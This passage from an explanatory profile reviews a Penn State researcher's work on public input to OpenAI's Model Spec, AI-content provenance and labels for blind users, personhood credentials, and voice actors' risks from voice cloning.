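OpenAI continued to collect public input. In January 2024 it formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build on the grant program, according to Reuters' *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024). OpenAI said it was designing a process to gather input from outside the company and use it to train its models. At OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* event that April, the speakers from the grant program came from two other teams, one at the University of Washington and one at the company Remesh. Many of the grant recipients Moats and Ganguly interviewed had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, although they praised it for not interfering with their work.

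The later work centered on the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. When OpenAI updated the document in February 2025, it said it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. They largely agreed with it, and the company made some changes where they did not. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something the company is still investing in.

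Public input has therefore changed OpenAI's rules, but it came through the kind of survey Sharma considers inadequate, and the company decided which changes to accept. No known change to an OpenAI model or to the Model Spec came from an Inclusive.AI vote. In their March 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues still describe wider use of the system as a future step. They suggest adding a "Challenge this Response" button to products such as ChatGPT so that users could dispute an answer, discuss it with others and vote on how the model should change.

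## What has she worked on and argued for at Penn State?

Sharma joined Penn State in August 2024, the month after she finished her doctorate. In *College of Information Sciences and Technology welcomes six new faculty members*, the college wrote that she studies emerging privacy and security issues, especially the needs and concerns of marginalized and underserved communities. She directs the Governance, Privacy, and Security Research Lab.

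Sharma's stated interests have gradually moved from blockchain towards AI since she was a student. In her first semester she taught a graduate class on usable security in blockchain, and her 2025 speaker biography for PEPR, a conference on privacy engineering, still lists blockchain as one of her three fields. Her *Research Summary* lists AI instead, and her September 2025 CV includes AI governance, "democratic AI" and the design of decision mechanisms among her interests.

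Some of her student projects continued after the move. Both main Inclusive.AI papers came out in this period, and she kept working with her former colleagues on blind people's private photographs. A 2025 paper examined how blind people use generative AI to manage their visual privacy. Participants wanted the software to run on their own devices and help them redact pictures. A 2026 computer-vision paper continues the work on the dataset made with blind participants.

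Her newer projects are about authenticity: where a piece of media came from, and whether the person behind an account is real.

### Detection and provenance

Software that detects AI-generated media usually looks for traces left by the generation process, such as unusual noise in an image or unnatural head movements. As the models improve, those traces can disappear, and researchers have to look for new ones. In Penn State's July 2025 *Q&A*, Sharma called this "a constant cat-and-mouse game" with "no end in sight". She wants to shift effort to provenance, a record of where a piece of digital content came from and how it was changed.

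Some evidence supports her view of detection. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 37.9 hours of recordings of celebrities and politicians, including 17.2 hours of deepfakes, or realistic AI-made imitations. Many detection methods did not work well on real-world recordings like these.

The main industry standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or AI tool that follows it attaches a record to each file it makes. The record includes a cryptographic signature and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The hash no longer matches if someone edits the file without updating the record, and the signature fails if someone edits the record. A platform such as TikTok can read the record and label the post.

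The record shows where content came from, not whether it is true. A genuine photograph can have a false caption, for example, and earlier research found that people often confuse origin with truth.

### Why people miss the labels

Most AI labels are visual, so a blind person may never learn that a video is AI-generated. In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how 15 sighted and 13 blind or low-vision people in the United States deal with such labels. Ayae Ide is Sharma's doctoral student, and Tory Park was a Penn State undergraduate. Their coauthors were Sharma and Jaron Mink of Arizona State University.

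Participants shared their screens over Zoom while looking at AI-generated videos, images and audio on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The team had chosen 12 items, each with some sign that AI had made it. Interviewers asked participants what their first impressions were and how they judged whether an item was real. If participants missed the signs, the interviewers pointed them out.

The table shows how many people used each kind of sign before any prompting.

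| Sign | Blind or low-vision (of 13) | Sighted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 5 | 4 |
| Comments | 1 | 6 |
| Description | 3 | 8 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Watermark | 0 | 8 |
| One-line platform label | 0 | 5 |
| Label hidden in the description | 1 | 1 |
| Rotating label | 0 | 1 |

The last three are labels that platforms designed for the purpose, but hardly any blind participants found them. They found titles more often because a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, announces titles early. A screen reader cannot read a watermark or a caption that is part of the video. One participant described having to listen to the screen reader and the video's soundtrack at the same time.

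Sighted people had trouble too. YouTube put its label behind a "more" button, and Instagram's label alternated with the location, so someone glancing at the post might see only "New York". The Instagram label's low score means little, though, because it appeared only in the mobile app and most participants used laptops. A blind participant with accessibility expertise called YouTube's wording "legalese".

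People probably notice even less in everyday use, because the participants had just been discussing AI-generated media and so had a reason to look for signs of it.

Ide and colleagues also describe four "mental models" of AI-generated media. They are closer to four ways in which participants differed:

- **How it is made.** Some people saw AI as a tool that follows a user's commands, while others emphasized the algorithm and its training data.
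- **How to recognize it.** Some trusted their intuition, for example when a video looked too perfect. Others wanted a watermark or another check.
- **Which senses to use.** Sighted people combined what they saw and heard, while blind people relied mainly on sound.
- **What it is good for.** Blind participants valued AI for making information accessible and tended to play down some of its risks. Sighted participants worried more about impersonation and about creative work becoming uniform.

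The third difference affects how to design a better label. Blind participants generally preferred a spoken notice before the video starts, but one sighted participant wanted it afterwards so that it wouldn't bias viewers. The team's most useful proposal is to store the disclosure in a standard format that any software can read. A screen reader could then announce it immediately, no matter where the platform displays it.

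A $60,000 Google Research Scholar Award, announced in 2025, funds the next step, designing provenance tools that blind and low-vision people can use. Google gives these awards to professors who earned their doctorates less than seven years ago. Ide leads the project, and Park and Mink are also on the team. Google has promoted the C2PA standard and owns YouTube, so it could use the results, but it also has an interest in what the team recommends.

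### Content without a record

People who want to deceive have little reason to attach a provenance record. A scammer can use a tool that doesn't add one, or take a screenshot, which creates a new file without the record. The C2PA signature can reveal tampering, but if the whole record is missing, there is nothing to check. According to Ide and colleagues, Meta acknowledges that it cannot detect AI-generated audio or video that lacks embedded signals.

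A watermark hidden in an image or sound is harder to remove than an attached record. But *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) cites research showing that strong watermarking of generative models is impossible under the proof's assumptions.

Missing labels are also hard to interpret. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require labels on AI-generated content but generally leave human-made content unmarked. An unlabeled picture might therefore be a real photograph or an AI-generated image whose maker ignored the rule. The experiment found no evidence that participants could reliably tell from a face whether AI had made it, so viewers may not notice when a label is wrong.

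Provenance is most useful to people who want others to believe them, such as a news agency proving that a photograph came from its camera. If nearly all honest publishers attached records, a missing record would be suspicious, but until then platforms still need detection for content without one. Sharma is right that better detectors will not end the contest, but neither will provenance. *Signals of Provenance* cannot settle the question because every item in it was openly labeled.

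The team's proposals partly address this. The researchers want governments or certified auditors to check that creators and platforms comply, and they suggest a public registry of AI-generated content that nobody could secretly alter. The registry would make disclosures easier to check, but it would miss any content that nobody registered.

### Proving that someone is a person

Another approach is to check the person instead of the content. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed to reveal as little else as possible. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) divide the process into two stages in *Personhood credentials*. During enrollment, someone gives an issuer evidence such as a passport or an iris scan. The issuer checks that this person has not already received one of its credentials, then provides one. During usage, a website requests proof that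 the user holds a credential.

The proof can rely on a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It shows the website that the user has a valid credential but doesn't reveal the user's name. A forum could use this to limit each person to one account, but someone might get around the limit with credentials from several issuers if the forum accepts them all.

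Proof of Humanity, one of the DAOs in Sharma's earlier study, required applicants to submit a video of themselves so that nobody could register twice. Ide and Sharma considered this invasive because the videos were public and showed people's faces clearly.

Sharma used a $40,000 seed grant from Penn State to study what people would accept in personhood credentials. In October 2024, she and Ide interviewed 23 people: ten living in the United States, twelve in the European Union or the United Kingdom, and one in New Zealand. After watching a short video about the credentials, the participants discussed six possible uses, including banking, health care, social media and AI chatbots, and sketched the features they wanted.

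Some participants saw clear benefits. One woman who earned money from online surveys suspected that bots were taking her places in them, and a gamer was tired of playing against bots. Others preferred the checks they already knew. One who had heard of World ID, which scans people's irises, said she would rather stay with email because she knew what data the company kept.

Most participants trusted governments more than other issuers, with nonprofit organizations second. Government ID was the most popular evidence for every use except social media and chatbots. But an issuer that people trusted to check their identity could also watch them. One participant did not want a government credential for social media because it would add "another layer of surveillance". Another worried that a small group of institutions would hold everyone's information and could abuse that power.

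Several of the participants' own ideas would make this worse. They suggested repeated face or fingerprint scans, blocking logins from unfamiliar places, and a video call in which applicants show the whole room to prove that nobody is coaching them. These measures are meant to stop people from lending or selling their credentials, a real risk because a credential alone cannot show who is using it. But each measure requires more personal data, and the credential was meant to reveal very little. One man wanted several companies to hold the same information so that they could catch each other's misuse. This would divide power among the companies but also give thieves more copies to steal.

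Participants who wanted credentials to expire after a set time, and didn't want the issuer to store sensitive details, stayed closer to the original idea. Ide and Sharma recommend letting people choose which evidence to provide, with stricter checks for more sensitive services.

A bank or an employer running a background check needs to know who someone is, not just that they are a real person. The interviewees' preference for government ID in banking may therefore be weak evidence about personhood credentials. None of them tried a working system, and 65% had a technology background.

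### Voice actors and the data that trains AI

One of the stricter checks that Ide and Sharma suggest combines a face scan with a voiceprint, the features of a voice that identify its owner. For Sharma's next project, *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors in the United States. Some feared that cloned voices could fool banks that identify customers by voice, which is a reason to be careful with the check that Ide and Sharma suggest. Yihao Zhou was Sharma's master's student, and Visar Berisha works at Arizona State University.

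Research on artists and AI had mostly examined whether artists had consented to the use of their work, received credit and been paid. The interviews show problems with all three. One contract allowed a publisher to clone an actor's voice, but the clause was in an exhibit that the actor never saw. Credit is common for audiobooks but rare in commercial work. Five participants reported hearing their audition recordings in released work that they hadn't been hired for.

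The man who supplied the original male voice for a major company's voice assistant had signed a contract covering any technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned that the company had rented out his voice, which was used in commercials and a video game without extra pay for him. Sharma and colleagues quote him as saying he has since negotiated better terms, but their table of incidents lists his attempt as a failure.

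PRAC3 adds three more concerns:

- **Privacy.** A voice can identify a person as well as entertain an audience. One actor said that performers had signed away the performance, "not the voice print".
- **Reputation.** Someone used AI to create pornographic scenes with an actor's voice from a video game.
- **Accountability.** When a TikTok user cloned words that an actor had never said, the actor did not know who would be responsible if the clips became more extreme.

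The older concerns mostly cover dealings between an actor and a client, while the new ones cover people who never signed anything. An actor may agree to a recording, be credited and paid well, and still have a stranger use the voice in a scam years later. Adding the new concerns is useful, but it doesn't give actors a way to trace the recording. Several actors wanted a watermark or another way to track it, which again depends on provenance.

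The evidence is also weaker than the table of 16 "reported" incidents suggests. Several entries repeat the same event, and Sharma and colleagues mark one as hypothetical. Some actors only suspected that a voice they heard was theirs.

In August 2025 Sharma gave a talk at Berkeley on Clontract, a system of AI agents for spotting risks in voice actors' contracts and negotiating control over their voice data. It is meant to catch hidden clauses, but it cannot help when someone copies a voice from the internet without a contract.

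The 2026 study V.O.I.C.E extends PRAC3 to other people. Sharma and colleagues combined 569 incidents from public databases, 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports from 187 people, including 96 voice actors. They sorted the risks into six broad categories and 82 specific ones, from identity fraud in job applications to harassment. In one incident, harassers used actors' cloned voices to read out personal information such as home addresses.

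Sharma and her colleagues argue that people whose voices are easy to find but who have little legal protection may face the greatest danger. A little-known audiobook narrator, for example, often cannot hire lawyers or get a platform's attention the way a film star can. The argument is plausible, but the incident counts are not enough to test it. Members of the public appear in 235 incidents and voice actors in 61, but there are far fewer voice actors, and the databases include only reported incidents. The researchers also say that their classification does not measure how common or severe the harms are.
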